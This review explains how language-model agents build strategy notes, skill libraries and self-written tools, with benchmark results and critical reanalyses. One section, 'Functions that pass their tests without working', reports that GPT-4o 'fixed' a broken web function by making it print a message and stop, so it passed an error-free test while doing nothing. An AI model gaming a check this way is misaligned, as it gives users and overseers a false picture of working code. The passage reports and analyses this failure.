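The model sometimes groups runs that have little in common and draws one lesson from them. The 19 puzzles came from six families with different rules. After ten rounds of updates, the notes held a single strategy, which was to treat the largest object as a frame, delete everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. This suited only some of the puzzles. GPT-5.4 followed it on a new puzzle, where the correct rule was to erase every object of one color, and failed all ten test grids, although without notes it solved all ten with an eight-line program.

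The model could tell the families apart. When it could retain solutions, its buffer eventually covered all six, but only after 568 examples. An agent that has to write a strategy after every eight examples must group its examples long before that.

A correct lesson can do harm if a rewrite removes the condition that limits when it applies. The rule from the online shop begins "When a question asks how many records match". If a rewrite shortens it to "Go through every page of the table", an agent that has already found the one order it needs will keep going through the remaining pages.

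AWM produced a similar rule on WebShop. One of its eight workflows advised the agent to continue to the next page until "a suitable item appears", without defining "suitable". With all eight workflows, GPT-5.4-mini clicked the next-page button 421 times over 50 tasks and bought the right product in 7 of them. With that workflow deleted, it clicked the button 181 times and bought the right product in 14 tasks.

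One of the six kinds of task in ALFWorld involves examining an object under a lamp. After GPT-5-nano had rewritten the agent's notes 200 times, 21 of the 38 notes contained advice to "always illuminate targets with the desklamp", even for tasks that didn't involve a lamp. An early tip that the agent can cool an object without first putting it inside the fridge had disappeared. With these notes, the solver Qwen3.5-9B completed 16 of 48 tasks, compared with 35 at its best and 15 without notes. GPT-5-nano is a small model, so a stronger one might have preserved more.

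Strategy notes can get worse when rewritten even if the system counts how often each one seems useful. ExpeL, for instance, keeps a vote count for each insight. In one run, its top insight began as specific advice for tasks that involve examining one object with another. Two hundred updates later it read "Prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which is too general to help with any task. It had 99 votes, but many were for earlier versions with different content.

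When an agent sees only similar tasks, its strategy notes can overfit by including incidental features of those tasks as part of the method. After repeated updates on puzzles from one family, agents could still solve exact repetitions but failed on simple variations. Similarly, in ALFWorld, ACE wrote a rule for heating objects that ended with putting a mug in a cabinet, although other tasks of the same kind involve different objects and destinations.

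### Why strategies ask more of a model than replay does

All three mistakes are failures of metacognition, since each comes from poor judgment about what to group or how far to generalize. In most of these systems the same model writes and checks the strategy, so if it writes a bad rule because it misunderstood something, the same misunderstanding can keep it from noticing that the rule is bad.

Replay requires fewer of these judgments. The system has to judge whether a run succeeded and whether it resembles the new task. The agent still has to adapt the old run, but it can read the new task as it does so and see, for example, that this month's request concerns refunded orders instead of cancelled ones. A model that writes a strategy in advance has to predict which details future tasks will share. If it leaves out a detail, the agent can't recover it from the strategy.

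This may explain why notes worked better than full trajectories in *Beyond Retrieval*. The model wrote each note from one run for one known task, so it didn't have to combine unrelated runs or guess what future tasks would need.

Zhang and colleagues compare the problem to a theory of human memory in which one system quickly stores individual experiences and another slowly extracts what they have in common. They recommend that agents keep the original runs as evidence and consolidate them selectively, after some delay. Agents can't keep every run forever, because the store would grow without limit.

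### Must the agent supply the metacognition itself?

According to Liu and van der Schaar, agents will need metacognition of their own to keep improving across many kinds of task. They divide it into three parts:

- Metacognitive knowledge covers what the agent can do, what a task demands, and which ways of learning are available.
- Metacognitive planning is the choice of what to learn next and how to learn it.
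- Metacognitive evaluation is the judgment of whether the learning is working, which then informs later plans.

They give the example of an athlete with strong endurance but poor agility who takes up a new sport. The athlete plans drills accordingly, watches the results, and hires a coach when practicing alone stops helping. In most current agents these decisions are extrinsic, meaning that designers fix the tasks, the learning method and the measure of success.

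Liu and van der Schaar see two limits to such fixed loops. First, if the tasks change, a loop that learns from checkable answers will not work on tasks that lack them, so a person has to redesign it. Second, the agent itself may change. For instance, its ability to produce solutions may outgrow its ability to verify them, which makes a loop that relies on self-checking less effective.

Liu and van der Schaar's evidence consists of three case studies. STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning leads to a correct answer, follows a loop that people designed. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, chooses its own tasks but always learns in the same way. Generative Agents, simulated characters in a game world, reflect on their experiences and change their plans. The systems differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of metacognition.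 The most direct evidence is that Voyager learned more when it chose its own tasks than when it followed an expert's curriculum, but this concerns only one part of planning. They say that their hypothesis needs systematic study.

Fixed loops can clearly produce some improvement. ACE, ReasoningBank and IBM's pipeline all extract lessons at times their designers chose, and all three improved at least some agents. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Like Humans*, provide another example with an agent that plays Atari games. A model reviews recent play and adds, deletes or keeps notes about how the game works. The number of steps k between reviews follows the rule

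k_new = k / γ, with γ < 1,

within a fixed minimum and maximum. If γ is 0.5, the interval doubles after every review until it reaches the maximum. The researchers call their agent metacognitive, but this formula takes no account of what the notes contain or whether they help, so the timing is extrinsic in Liu and van der Schaar's sense. The agent scored higher than the methods it was compared with on 9 of 12 games that it hadn't trained on. It also updated its weights while playing, so the notes can't take all the credit.

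None of this refutes a claim about sustained improvement, because most of these experiments were short. The 400-step puzzle experiments are a better test, with mixed results. Fixed loops that updated the notes after every batch declined, as Liu and van der Schaar would expect, but so did agents with full control of their notes. The most reliable approach was to keep the solutions without merging them, a simple rule that people could set in advance. The evidence shows that an agent's learning depends on good decisions about what to generalize, but not that the agent has to make those decisions itself, and current models often make them badly. Liu and van der Schaar allow for a division of labor between people and agents.

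### Learning how to revise skills

An agent might make better decisions of this kind if it could learn from the results of earlier ones. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Learning from Revision Consequences* with a system called HMED. Its agent has a library of task skills and a written procedure for improving that library. The procedure includes how to analyze failures, which past experience to consult, and when to modify a skill instead of adding one. HMED also revises the procedure itself.

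The difficulty is to tell whether a revision helped. If the skills improve afterward, the new procedure may be better, or it may have started from an easier position. HMED therefore makes a controlled comparison:

1. A model notices a problem in a completed attempt to improve the skills, and proposes a change to the procedure.
2. The system restores the skill library and history from the start of that attempt.
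3. It runs the old and new procedures separately from this point, and again from a second starting point.
4. It adopts the new procedure if the average gain is larger than with the old one.
5. It records what changed and what followed, even if it rejects the revision. The model reads these records before it proposes the next change.

From the first starting point, the old procedure left the skills' score at 0.80, while the new one raised it to 0.84. From the second, neither procedure improved the score. The new procedure's average advantage was 0.02, so HMED adopted the revision. This is weak evidence for a lasting change, since each run had only two steps.

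On ALFWorld, Qwen3-32B solved 45.2 percent of tasks without skills, 51.5 percent with an earlier system that also revises its improvement procedure, and 54.1 percent with HMED. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 71.5, 76.5 and 80.6 percent, respectively. When HMED still compared procedures but did not show the model the records of earlier revisions, Qwen's score fell to 49.3 percent. The records therefore seem to have contributed more than the selection of good revisions.

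In 15 of 33 clear cases on ALFWorld and 18 of 24 on ScienceWorld, the controlled comparison gave the opposite result from the simpler method of checking whether the skills had improved after a revision. At least one of the methods must often be misleading, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

Feng and colleagues tested whether the agent had learned a better way to improve. They froze the final procedure, reset the skill library to its initial state, and had the agent rebuild it on different tasks. HMED's procedure beat the earlier system's by 1.2 points with Qwen and 0.6 points with DeepSeek. The test set had about 67 tasks, so each difference is less than one task.

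## Writing new tools from experience: Voyager and web agents

Code is easier to test than strategy notes. An agent can turn a successful run into a program, run the program on the same task, and store it only if it works. Voyager, an early system of this kind, learned to play Minecraft, and later agents have applied the idea to websites and robots.

### Voyager in Minecraft

Minecraft has no fixed goal. Players gather materials and make tools, and each better tool lets them gather better materials, from wood to stone, iron and diamond. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, had GPT-4 play by writing JavaScript programs out of ready-made commands for moving, mining and crafting. The agent repeats these steps:

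1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's possessions, its surroundings, and the tasks it has completed or failed so far. In a desert, for instance, it should collect sand and cactus before it looks for iron. This is the automatic curriculum, and its overall goal is "discovering as many diverse things as possible".
2. The harness retrieves the five most relevant programs from the library.
3. GPT-4 writes a new program, which can call the retrieved ones.
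4. The harness runs the program and returns the game's messages and any errors.
5. A second instance of GPT-4 reads the task and the agent's state, and decides whether the program achieved the task. If it did not, this instance suggests a correction and GPT-4 revises the code. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
6. If the program worked, GPT-3.5 writes a description of it. The harness stores the program under the embedding of that description.

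The feedback in step 4 is often specific enough to guide a repair. In one case the agent was two planks short of making a stick, and GPT-4 added code to get the planks. In another, the program failed because Minecraft has no acacia axe, and GPT-4 changed it to make a wooden axe.

### What Voyager's library contributed

Voyager discovered 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, about 3.3 times as many as the other agents. Those agents used methods designed for text tasks and had no curriculum, so the ablations are more informative than this comparison. The number of items fell by 93 percent with a random curriculum and by 73 percent without the self-check in step 5. Without the library, the agent's discoveries leveled off after a while.

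In a separate test, Wang and colleagues measured the library's value on new tasks. They put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and asked it to make four items. The table shows the average number of rounds it needed and the number of successes in three attempts.

| Task | Voyager without its library | Voyager with its library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 36 (2) | 19 (3) | 39 (1) |
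| Golden sword | 30 (3) | 18 (3) | 30 (1) |
| Lava bucket | 27 (3) | 21 (3) | – (0) |
| Compass | 26 (3) | 18 (3) | 30 (2) |

The programs were useful to an agent that had not written them, the general-purpose agent AutoGPT, which failed every attempt without the library. For Voyager, the library mostly saved time, since the version without it still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts. A new Minecraft world has a different map but the same rules, so a program for making a compass still works there, whereas a program written for one website may not work on another.

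*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, credits Voyager with setting the pattern for later skill libraries in robotics, which differ mainly in what they store and in the test a new entry must pass. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that the Minecraft agent Odyssey started with 223 skills, including some of Voyager's programs, and that a small model without that library mostly failed to write code that ran. *EvoSkill* (2026) traces today's skill packages, most of which people write by hand, back to Voyager.

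### One problem, one kind of problem, or a growing library

Several papers from 2023 describe language models that make their own tools, but the tools serve different purposes. In *CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a tool to solve the current problem. Given a puzzle about three unknown numbers, ChatGPT first writes a function that solves any set of three linear equations. In a separate step, it writes code that calls the function with the numbers given in the puzzle. If the code fails, the model uses the error message to correct the code.

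CREATOR solved 59.7 percent of the competition problems it attempted from the MATH benchmark. Ordinary programs with the same chance of repair solved 53.9 percent, and writing the function and the call in one step solved 57.2 percent. Writing them in separate steps therefore helped, even though the agent did not keep the function for later problems.

Qian and colleagues tested reuse separately, with 100 groups of three problems that share a method. When the model received a correct function from one problem in the group, its accuracy rose from 63.0 to 78.3 percent. Results improved in 39 groups and got worse in two. However, the researchers had already grouped the problems and chosen a correct function, and these are the difficult steps for an agent with a large store.

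*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* describes how a model can make one tool for many problems of the same kind. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a Python function from three solved examples and test it on three more. The cheaper GPT-3.5 then handled 240 new problems by translating each one into a call to the function. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Kind of problem | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with the tool | GPT-4 alone |
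|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects from clues | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 |
| Tracking objects that people swap | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Closing open brackets | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 |
| Sorting words | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 |
| Chinese remainder theorem | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Finding a time for a meeting | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 |

The savings grow with the number of problems. If a GPT-4 call costs C and a GPT-3.5 call costs c, solving n problems costs about nC with GPT-4 alone, or nc + C if GPT-4 makes a tool in one call and GPT-3.5 uses it on each problem. At the time, C was more than 15 times c, so 240 problems would cost at least 3,600c with GPT-4 alone and about 390c with a tool that took ten GPT-4 calls to make. GPT-4o's reusable program for the Game of 24 in the Dynamic Cheatsheet experiments was also a tool of this kind.

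The tests did little to improve the tools. At the testing stage the model could correct its calls to a function but not the function itself, and error messages led to a successful correction in only 2 of 60 trials. The tests were more useful as examples of how to call the function.

Voyager uses its library for a stream of different tasks, so the agent must also decide whether an existing tool fits and when to write a new one. Cai and colleagues gave these decisions to a third model, the dispatcher. It chose the right tool 95 percent of the time and correctly judged whether a new one was necessary 96 percent of the time. The test was easy because it had only six clearly distinct kinds of problem. A growing library is also worthwhile only if its tools are reused, and some libraries were hardly reused at all.

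### How a run becomes a function

On a website, the raw material for a function is a sequence of clicks and entries. In the online shop, the agent might have filtered the list of orders like this:

```python
click("Sales")
click("Orders")
select_option("Status", "Cancelled")
fill("From", "2026-02-01")
fill("To", "2026-02-28")
click("Apply filters")
```

A model can rewrite the sequence as a function and add a test:

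```python
def show_orders(status, start, end):
    """List orders with this status, placed from start to end."""
    click("Sales")
    click("Orders")
    select_option("Status", status)
    fill("From", start)
    fill("To", end)
    click("Apply filters")

# Test
show_orders("Cancelled", "2026-02-01", "2026-02-28")
assert read_text("Records found") == "47"
```

The status and the two dates came from the manager's request, so they become parameters. The names of the menus, fields and button belong to the website, so they stay fixed.

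The function works only if the agent is logged in, the page has a single button called "Apply filters", and no filter remains from an earlier search. If the page is still filtered to one customer's orders, the function adds its own filters to that one and lists too few orders without raising an error.

The test covers one status and one month on the current version of the site. It would not reveal the problem with leftover filters, because it starts from a fresh page. If the shop later renames the button "Apply", the last line will fail with an error, and the agent can go back to using the page step by step. If the shop instead changes the date fields to mean the shipping date, every line will still run, but the agent will get the wrong list.

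### Agent Skill Induction: running the task again

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, built a web agent that writes such functions as it works through its tasks. Their method is called Agent Skill Induction, or ASI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acts as the agent, the programmer and the judge, without access to the correct answers. In one example, the agent has to find out how many of a shop's reviews mention the word "satisfied":

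1. The agent opens the list of reviews, searches for the word and answers 2.
2. The judge approves the run. The harness removes any steps that caused errors, and the model shortens the reasoning between the others.
3. The model writes two functions, one that opens the list of reviews and one that searches it. It then rewrites the run so that it calls them.
4. The harness cuts off everything after the last function call, including the answer. If the answer stayed in, the new run would end with the correct number even if the functions did nothing.
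5. The harness runs this shortened version on the website, and the agent has to finish the task from there.
6. The functions join the agent's set of actions if the judge approves the new run, the run used at least one of them, and every call to them changed the page.

ASI's functions passed this check in 15.6 percent of cases. AWM, which doesn't test its text workflows, added new ones in 31.4 percent of cases.

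The check shows that the functions can reproduce a run, but not that the run was correct, and a judge that missed a mistake the first time will probably miss it again.

On the 812 tasks of WebArena, ASI did better than AWM and took fewer steps:

| Method | Tasks solved (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| No stored skills | 32.7 | 5.6 |
| AWM | 36.3 | 5.9 |
| ASI | 40.4 | 5.0 |

ASI solved about 33 more tasks than AWM. The advantages of 23.5 and 11.3 percent given in the paper's abstract are relative increases. A function call counts as one step even when it performs several clicks, so ASI reduces the number of decisions the model makes rather than the number of clicks.

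### The same skills as text

To find out why ASI did better, Wang and colleagues gave the agent skills in different forms on the 187 shopping tasks.

| What the agent had | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| No stored skills | 32.6 |
| Untested skills, as text | 32.6 |
| Tested functions to read but not call | 36.4 |
| Tested functions, rewritten as text | 39.0 |
| Tested functions to call | 40.1 |

The agent solved only two more tasks when it could call the skills as functions than when it read the same skills as text. It solved 12 more tasks with the tested text than with the untested text. Most of ASI's advantage on this site therefore came from storing better skills rather than from executing them. The agent did worse when it could read the functions but not call them, because it often tried to call them anyway.

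Testing may not fully explain why the skills were better. The model wrote the untested skills as text from the start, and they often included unnecessary steps or combined separate jobs, such as searching for a product and adding it to a wish list. Having to write a function with a clear purpose may have improved the skills even before testing removed the bad ones.

Functions helped more on long, repetitive requests, such as putting five different products in the shopping cart. Across five websites, ASI completed between 55 and 100 percent of the required parts of such requests, compared with 40 to 74 percent for AWM and 33 to 58 percent without skills. The agent needed 4 steps with ASI and 27 with AWM to change a billing and a shipping address. Without skills, it reached the 50-step limit before finishing. The researchers wrote these requests to show the advantage of functions, so ordinary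 tasks will usually benefit less.

### SkillWeaver: practicing before the tasks arrive

ASI can write functions only for the kinds of task that users give it. *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent practice on each website first. In each of 160 rounds per site, GPT-4o either attempts a new skill or tests an old one. To attempt a new skill, it proposes a useful shortcut, tries to carry it out, and judges from the actions and a final screenshot whether it succeeded. If it did, it writes a Python function with a description, the conditions for using it, and a log of past uses. The harness then runs the function with inputs the model makes up, and the model repairs any errors.

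One function was supposed to delete old branches of a project on GitLab, the code-hosting site. It had to type "delete" into a text box to confirm, but the page also had a search box, so the function failed. GPT-4o revised the code to look for the text box only inside the confirmation window.

With its functions, GPT-4o solved 29.8 percent of WebArena tasks, up from 22.6 percent. On four live websites, it solved 32 of 57 tasks, up from 23. WebArena's scoring has some errors, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact percentages. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses a later release with audited tasks and answers. On the forum and shopping sites, the functions worked about as well as official interfaces written by people. They did worse on GitLab and the map site, which have extensive official interfaces.

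Zheng and colleagues also gave GPT-4o's functions to the weaker GPT-4o-mini, whose score rose from 9.2 to 14.1 percent. This was a large relative gain, but the model still scored well below GPT-4o without functions. In Cai and colleagues' tool-making experiments, a weaker model with a tool often matched a stronger one because a single call solved the whole problem. A web agent has to choose among many functions, supply the right inputs, and do the rest of the task itself. Even GPT-4o sometimes failed at this. It ignored a recipe-search function when asked for a hamburger recipe, and when asked for cookies without nuts, it searched for "chocolate chip, -nuts" and found nothing.

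### Functions that pass their tests without working

SkillWeaver marked a function as verified if it ran without raising an error. One function, meant to update a product's stock, could not find the buttons it needed. GPT-4o's repair added conditions that made the function print a message and stop whenever a button was missing. The new version no longer raised errors, so it could pass the test without updating anything. ASI's check would probably have rejected it, because it doesn't count calls that change nothing on the page.

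Some functions are hard to test. To test one that adds a collaborator to a project, the agent needed a real person's email address, which it didn't have. Another function checks out everything in the shopping cart, and running it placed an order. This is harmless in WebArena's copy of a shop, but on live websites SkillWeaver instructs the agent to avoid actions with side effects, which also keeps it from learning to perform them.

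### When the page changes

A function that passes a good test can still break later. ASI's functions often identify buttons and fields by numbers that the browser software assigns. These numbers can change whenever the page updates, so a number may be right for the first line of a function and wrong for the second. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* reports that the function may then do nothing, raise an error or click on the wrong thing. An agent that works step by step avoids this problem because it reads the new numbers before each action. A function could also consult the model before each line, but it would lose most of its speed. SkillWeaver instead identifies most elements by their type and visible name, such as a button called "Place Order". These references still work when the numbers change, but they break if the element is renamed.

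Redesigns cause similar trouble over longer periods. *SKILL.nb* (2026) compares three versions of GitLab. In version 15.7, a user opens a project's history by clicking the number of commits (saved changes). Versions 16.11 and 18.9 have a History button, but in different places. Citing research on automated software tests, *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) reports that recorded web procedures break mostly because elements and layouts change, and less often because a site removes a function.

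Moving to another website is an extreme case of the same problem. ASI's product-search function, learned on WebArena's shop, also worked on the retailer Target's website. Its sorting function did not, because it used a drop-down menu and Target opens a sidebar instead. The agent usually noticed this and did not use the function. Each method attempted ten shopping tasks, of which ASI solved 90 percent and AWM 80 percent. AWM did slightly better on map tasks, solving 100 percent to ASI's 93.3 percent, because a workflow written in words lets the agent adapt to a new layout.

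*DRIVE* (2026) describes a system that records whether each function in its library found its elements and had the expected effect, then repairs or deletes the ones that failed. Some failures will remain, because an unexpected pop-up or a slow page can make correct code fail. *SkillShift-Bench* therefore leaves the library as it is and adapts the part of the agent that carries out the procedures. Jiang and colleagues note that few systems look for such changes before a skill fails. An operator who stores code therefore has to maintain it like other software. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, list this work as testing, tracking versions, and managing the other software the code depends on.

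### Agents that edit their own code

The broadest form of tool writing lets an agent change the rest of its program, including its prompts, tools and workflow, as well as add new functions. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presents a coding agent that does this. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with trial and selection. It keeps an archive of agents and selects some to modify their own code, each producing a new agent. A new agent enters the archive only if it compiles and can still edit code, since otherwise it could not produce further versions. The archive keeps older agents, so the search can branch from one of them when a newer line stops improving. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists two successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine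 guides its search by the estimated potential of a whole family of agents, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a software problem.

### RoboSkill: code stored with its failures

A robot can run the same code twice and get different results, because an object may slip or a camera may give a wrong distance. RoboSkill, the system presented in *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026), therefore packages each skill's programs with written advice, descriptions of failed attempts with corrections, and complete trajectories, so each package holds experience at all three levels.

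In one task, the robot had to put cream cheese in a basket but failed to grasp the cheese. The agent suspected it had the wrong table height, and the camera's estimate was uncertain. It lowered the arm until the sensors registered contact, measured a height of about 0.446 meters, and tried again. The program for this measurement can go into the package for later tasks, along with the reason for using it. At the start of a new task, the agent reads short descriptions of the available packages and chooses up to three.

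The researchers tested four current models on ten simulated tasks, with four runs of each. A model could reset the scene and try again within four hours. The table compares results with and without stored skills.

| Model | Success on first attempt (%) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.5 → 97.5 | 18.5 → 17.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.5 → 52.5 | 94.5 → 35.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 85.0 → 97.5 | 34.8 → 12.5 |
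| Opus 5 | 60.0 → 80.0 | 80.9 → 22.3 |

GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 eventually completed every run even without skills, so skills only reduced the attempts and time they needed. With real robot arms, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 91.7 to 100 percent on easy tasks and from 80.0 to 88.3 percent on hard ones, which is five more successes out of 60 in each group.

These packages usually included one from the same task, which makes reuse easier. When the agent had only a package from a different task, GPT-5.6 Sol's first-attempt success rose from 30 to 44 percent, while Opus 5's fell from 60 to 56 percent. Both models finished faster. Extra packages could also lower success. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on its first attempt 67.5 percent of the time with one package from the same task, but 52.5 percent when it could choose up to three.

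In RoboSkill, the agent reviews its own records and writes the package when the task ends, with no equivalent of ASI's second run. Other robot systems are stricter. In *ASPIRE* (2026), a repair enters the shared library only after a separate agent has repeated it successfully. The system in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) checks new code before storing it but labels it experimental, and raises its reliability rating only through later use.

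## Tool libraries that were hardly reused: LEGO-Prover and TroVE

An agent may store a working tool and never use it again. Voyager and ASI called their stored programs in later tasks, but two mathematics systems published at conferences in 2024 rarely reused what they stored. LEGO-Prover collects proved statements for use in later proofs, and TroVE collects Python functions while it solves word problems. Both scored higher than simpler methods, and their developers attributed the gains to the libraries. Other researchers then found almost no reuse, and most of the advantage disappeared when the simpler methods had the same amount of computation.

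### LEGO-Prover: a library of lemmas

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. *LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes a system that translates proofs from English into the language of one such assistant, Isabelle. Its library holds lemmas, which are smaller statements that help to prove larger ones. One part of the system, the prover, works on the problems:

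1. The model breaks the English proof into steps and lists lemmas that might help.
2. The harness retrieves stored lemmas that resemble the problem or the items on this list.
3. The model writes the formal proof. It can copy the retrieved lemmas, adapt them or write new ones.
4. Isabelle checks the result. New lemmas that pass enter the library. Those that fail join a list of requests, together with the lemmas from step 1.

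Meanwhile, a second part, the evolver, tries to prove the requested lemmas and rewrites stored ones to make them more general or more complex. It produced about 89 percent of the library's 22,532 lemmas.

The tests used miniF2F, a set of 488 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. With ChatGPT, LEGO-Prover proved 50.0 percent of the problems in the test half, compared with 45.5 percent for the best earlier method. In a shorter experiment on the other half, removing the library and the evolver lowered the success rate from 50.4 to 47.1 percent, a difference of eight problems.

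### TroVE: fifteen programs for each problem

In *TroVE* (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024), a small model, CodeLlama-7B, answers questions by writing Python programs. It writes 15 programs for each question, of which five ignore the library, five create a new function, and five import a stored one. The harness runs them all and takes the most common answer. Among the programs that give that answer, it picks the one with the fewest operations and adds any new function in that program to the library.

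Every 200 questions, the harness deletes functions used fewer than ½ log₁₀ n times, where n is the number of questions so far. After 1,000 questions the threshold is 1.5, so a function needs at least two uses to stay. TroVE correctly answered 20 percent of 3,201 problems from the MATH benchmark, compared with 12 percent for the same model without a library.

### One reused lemma and three reused functions

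In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked how often the stored tools appeared in more than one solution. They counted a lemma that appeared in two proofs as reused once.

LEGO-Prover's published logs cover the final, successful attempt at each solved problem. Of more than 20,000 lemmas, 1,233 appeared in the prompts for these attempts. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two proofs, and none appeared in three. Even when lemmas with the same name but different text are included, there were only six reuses.

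LEGO-Prover had drawn a more favorable conclusion from the same kind of evidence. It reported that retrieved lemmas helped with 24 percent of 135 solved problems, and that in about half of these cases the model copied a lemma directly. This is compatible with low reuse, because a lemma can help with one problem and never be used again. In the paper's example of copying, the lemma states that x + 1/(2x) ≥ √2 for every positive x, which is also the result to be proved in the new problem. A lemma that specific is of little use for other problems.

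TroVE's logs were not public, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran the system. Its final libraries held 15 functions, not counting lines that only import standard Python packages. Across all 3,201 problems, correct solutions reused a stored function three times, twice to test for prime numbers and once to test for perfect squares.

### Taking reuse away

When LEGO-Prover's developers removed the library, they also removed the evolver, which gives the system a second chance to prove lemmas that had failed. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues instead gave each problem its own library and list of requests, so the only change was that lemmas could not pass from one problem to another. In two runs on 12 problems with GPT-4o-mini, this version solved only one problem fewer than the full system. The researchers suggest that LEGO-Prover benefits mainly from self-correction, since the evolver keeps retrying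 the steps that failed.

For TroVE, they removed the five programs that import a function but kept the total at 15. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects tested, including from 25.8 to 29.0 percent in number theory. They attribute TroVE's performance to the vote among the programs' answers. For example, a model might get the right answer in 40 percent of its programs and make a different mistake each time it fails. A single program would then usually be wrong, but among 15 programs the right answer would get about six votes and each wrong answer only one.

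Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are limited. With only 12 problems, each one changes the score by about eight percentage points, and a lemma has fewer chances to be reused. A library may not help at all on the MATH problems, because they vary widely and standard Python packages already cover most of what they have in common. The systems might therefore reuse tools on other tasks.

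### Lemmas as models to imitate

A stored lemma could help without being copied. LEGO-Prover's developers had argued that many lemmas serve as examples for the model to adapt. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, call this soft reuse and tested for it with a measure of shared text. In effect, it is

s = 1 − d / N,

where N is the number of words and symbols in the lemma, and d is the smallest number of them that one must delete or replace so that the rest appear in the proof in the same order. Extra text in the proof doesn't count against the lemma. If a lemma has 20 words and symbols and five need to go, s is 0.75.

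The researchers compared lemmas that the system had retrieved for the prover with others it had written but not retrieved. The retrieved lemmas matched at least one proof more closely, so the model did imitate them. But they were no more likely than the others to match two proofs. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 proofs contained a retrieved lemma word for word, but no lemma appeared word for word in more than one. Retrieval was partly responsible, because some problems had no retrieved lemmas in common with any other problem. The measure would miss cases in which the model borrowed an idea but expressed it in different terms.

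### The price of an attempt

LEGO-Prover's developers gave each system the same number of attempts per problem. But a LEGO-Prover attempt costs more because the evolver runs alongside the prover and the prover works in two stages. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues estimate that it costs about six times as much as an attempt by Draft-Sketch-Prove, an earlier method that only asks the model to translate the English proof. With the reasoning model o3-mini, it costs 14 times as much. The table shows the percentage of problems proved, averaged over three runs.

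| Model | Test problems | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 244 | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | about 49 | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | about 24 | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

With the two stronger models, LEGO-Prover's lead disappears at equal cost. A library might need time to grow before it helps, so the researchers also let Draft-Sketch-Prove run until it had spent about as much as a full LEGO-Prover run. With GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, Draft-Sketch-Prove still did as well as LEGO-Prover or better. The researchers could not afford the full comparison with o3-mini.

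Oddly, LEGO-Prover did much worse with GPT-4o-mini than it had originally done with an older model, and the researchers found no sign that the prompts caused this. The cost comparison is also between two different systems, so it shows that LEGO-Prover was a poor use of money on these problems but doesn't isolate the effect of its library.

### TroVE with a fair baseline

Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, gave the plain model 15 programs per problem too.

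| Method | Programs per problem | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model, original result | probably 1 | 12 |
| Plain model, rerun | 1 | 14 |
| Plain model, rerun | 15 | 24 |
| TroVE, original result | 15 | 20 |
| TroVE, rerun | 15 | 22 |
| TroVE, rerun with the vote corrected | 15 | 25 |

The last row corrects an error in TroVE's code. The 2024 paper describes one vote among all 15 programs, but the code held a vote within each group of five and then another among the three winners. Suppose the right answer gets two votes in each group and a different wrong answer gets the other three each time. The right answer leads by six votes to three overall, but it loses in every group, so it never reaches the final vote.

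The corrected TroVE leads by one point, which is not statistically significant. Almost all of the original eight-point gain therefore came from comparing 15 programs with what was probably one. In 2024, TroVE had seemed to do better in number theory without its imported functions, scoring 29.0 percent. In the rerun with the corrected vote, the full system scores 30 percent, so the library probably did no harm.

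Choosing among the programs matters far more than the library. If a perfect judge picked the right answer whenever one of the 15 programs produced it, TroVE would score 44 percent and the plain model 43 percent. The study shares one author with the two LEGO-Prover studies and tests only one small model from 2023. Early results on three sets of table questions agreed with its findings.

### Web agents with more steps instead of a library

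The same question applies to systems that extract workflows, lessons or functions from an agent's runs. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* compares three of them, AWM, ASI and ReasoningBank, with a plain agent. Those three could take up to 10 steps per task, while the plain agent could take up to 15. The plain agent's harness also removed duplicate text from the pages it read. The table shows the percentage of 655 WebArena tasks solved, averaged over three runs, with thousands of tokens per task in parentheses.

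| Model | Plain agent | AWM | ASI | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8 (74) | 39.3 (99) | 41.0 (107) | 39.3 (83) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.7 (90) | 27.0 (89) | 29.0 (100) | 24.6 (81) |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 42.1 (96) | 38.0 (115) | 40.2 (126) | 37.0 (102) |

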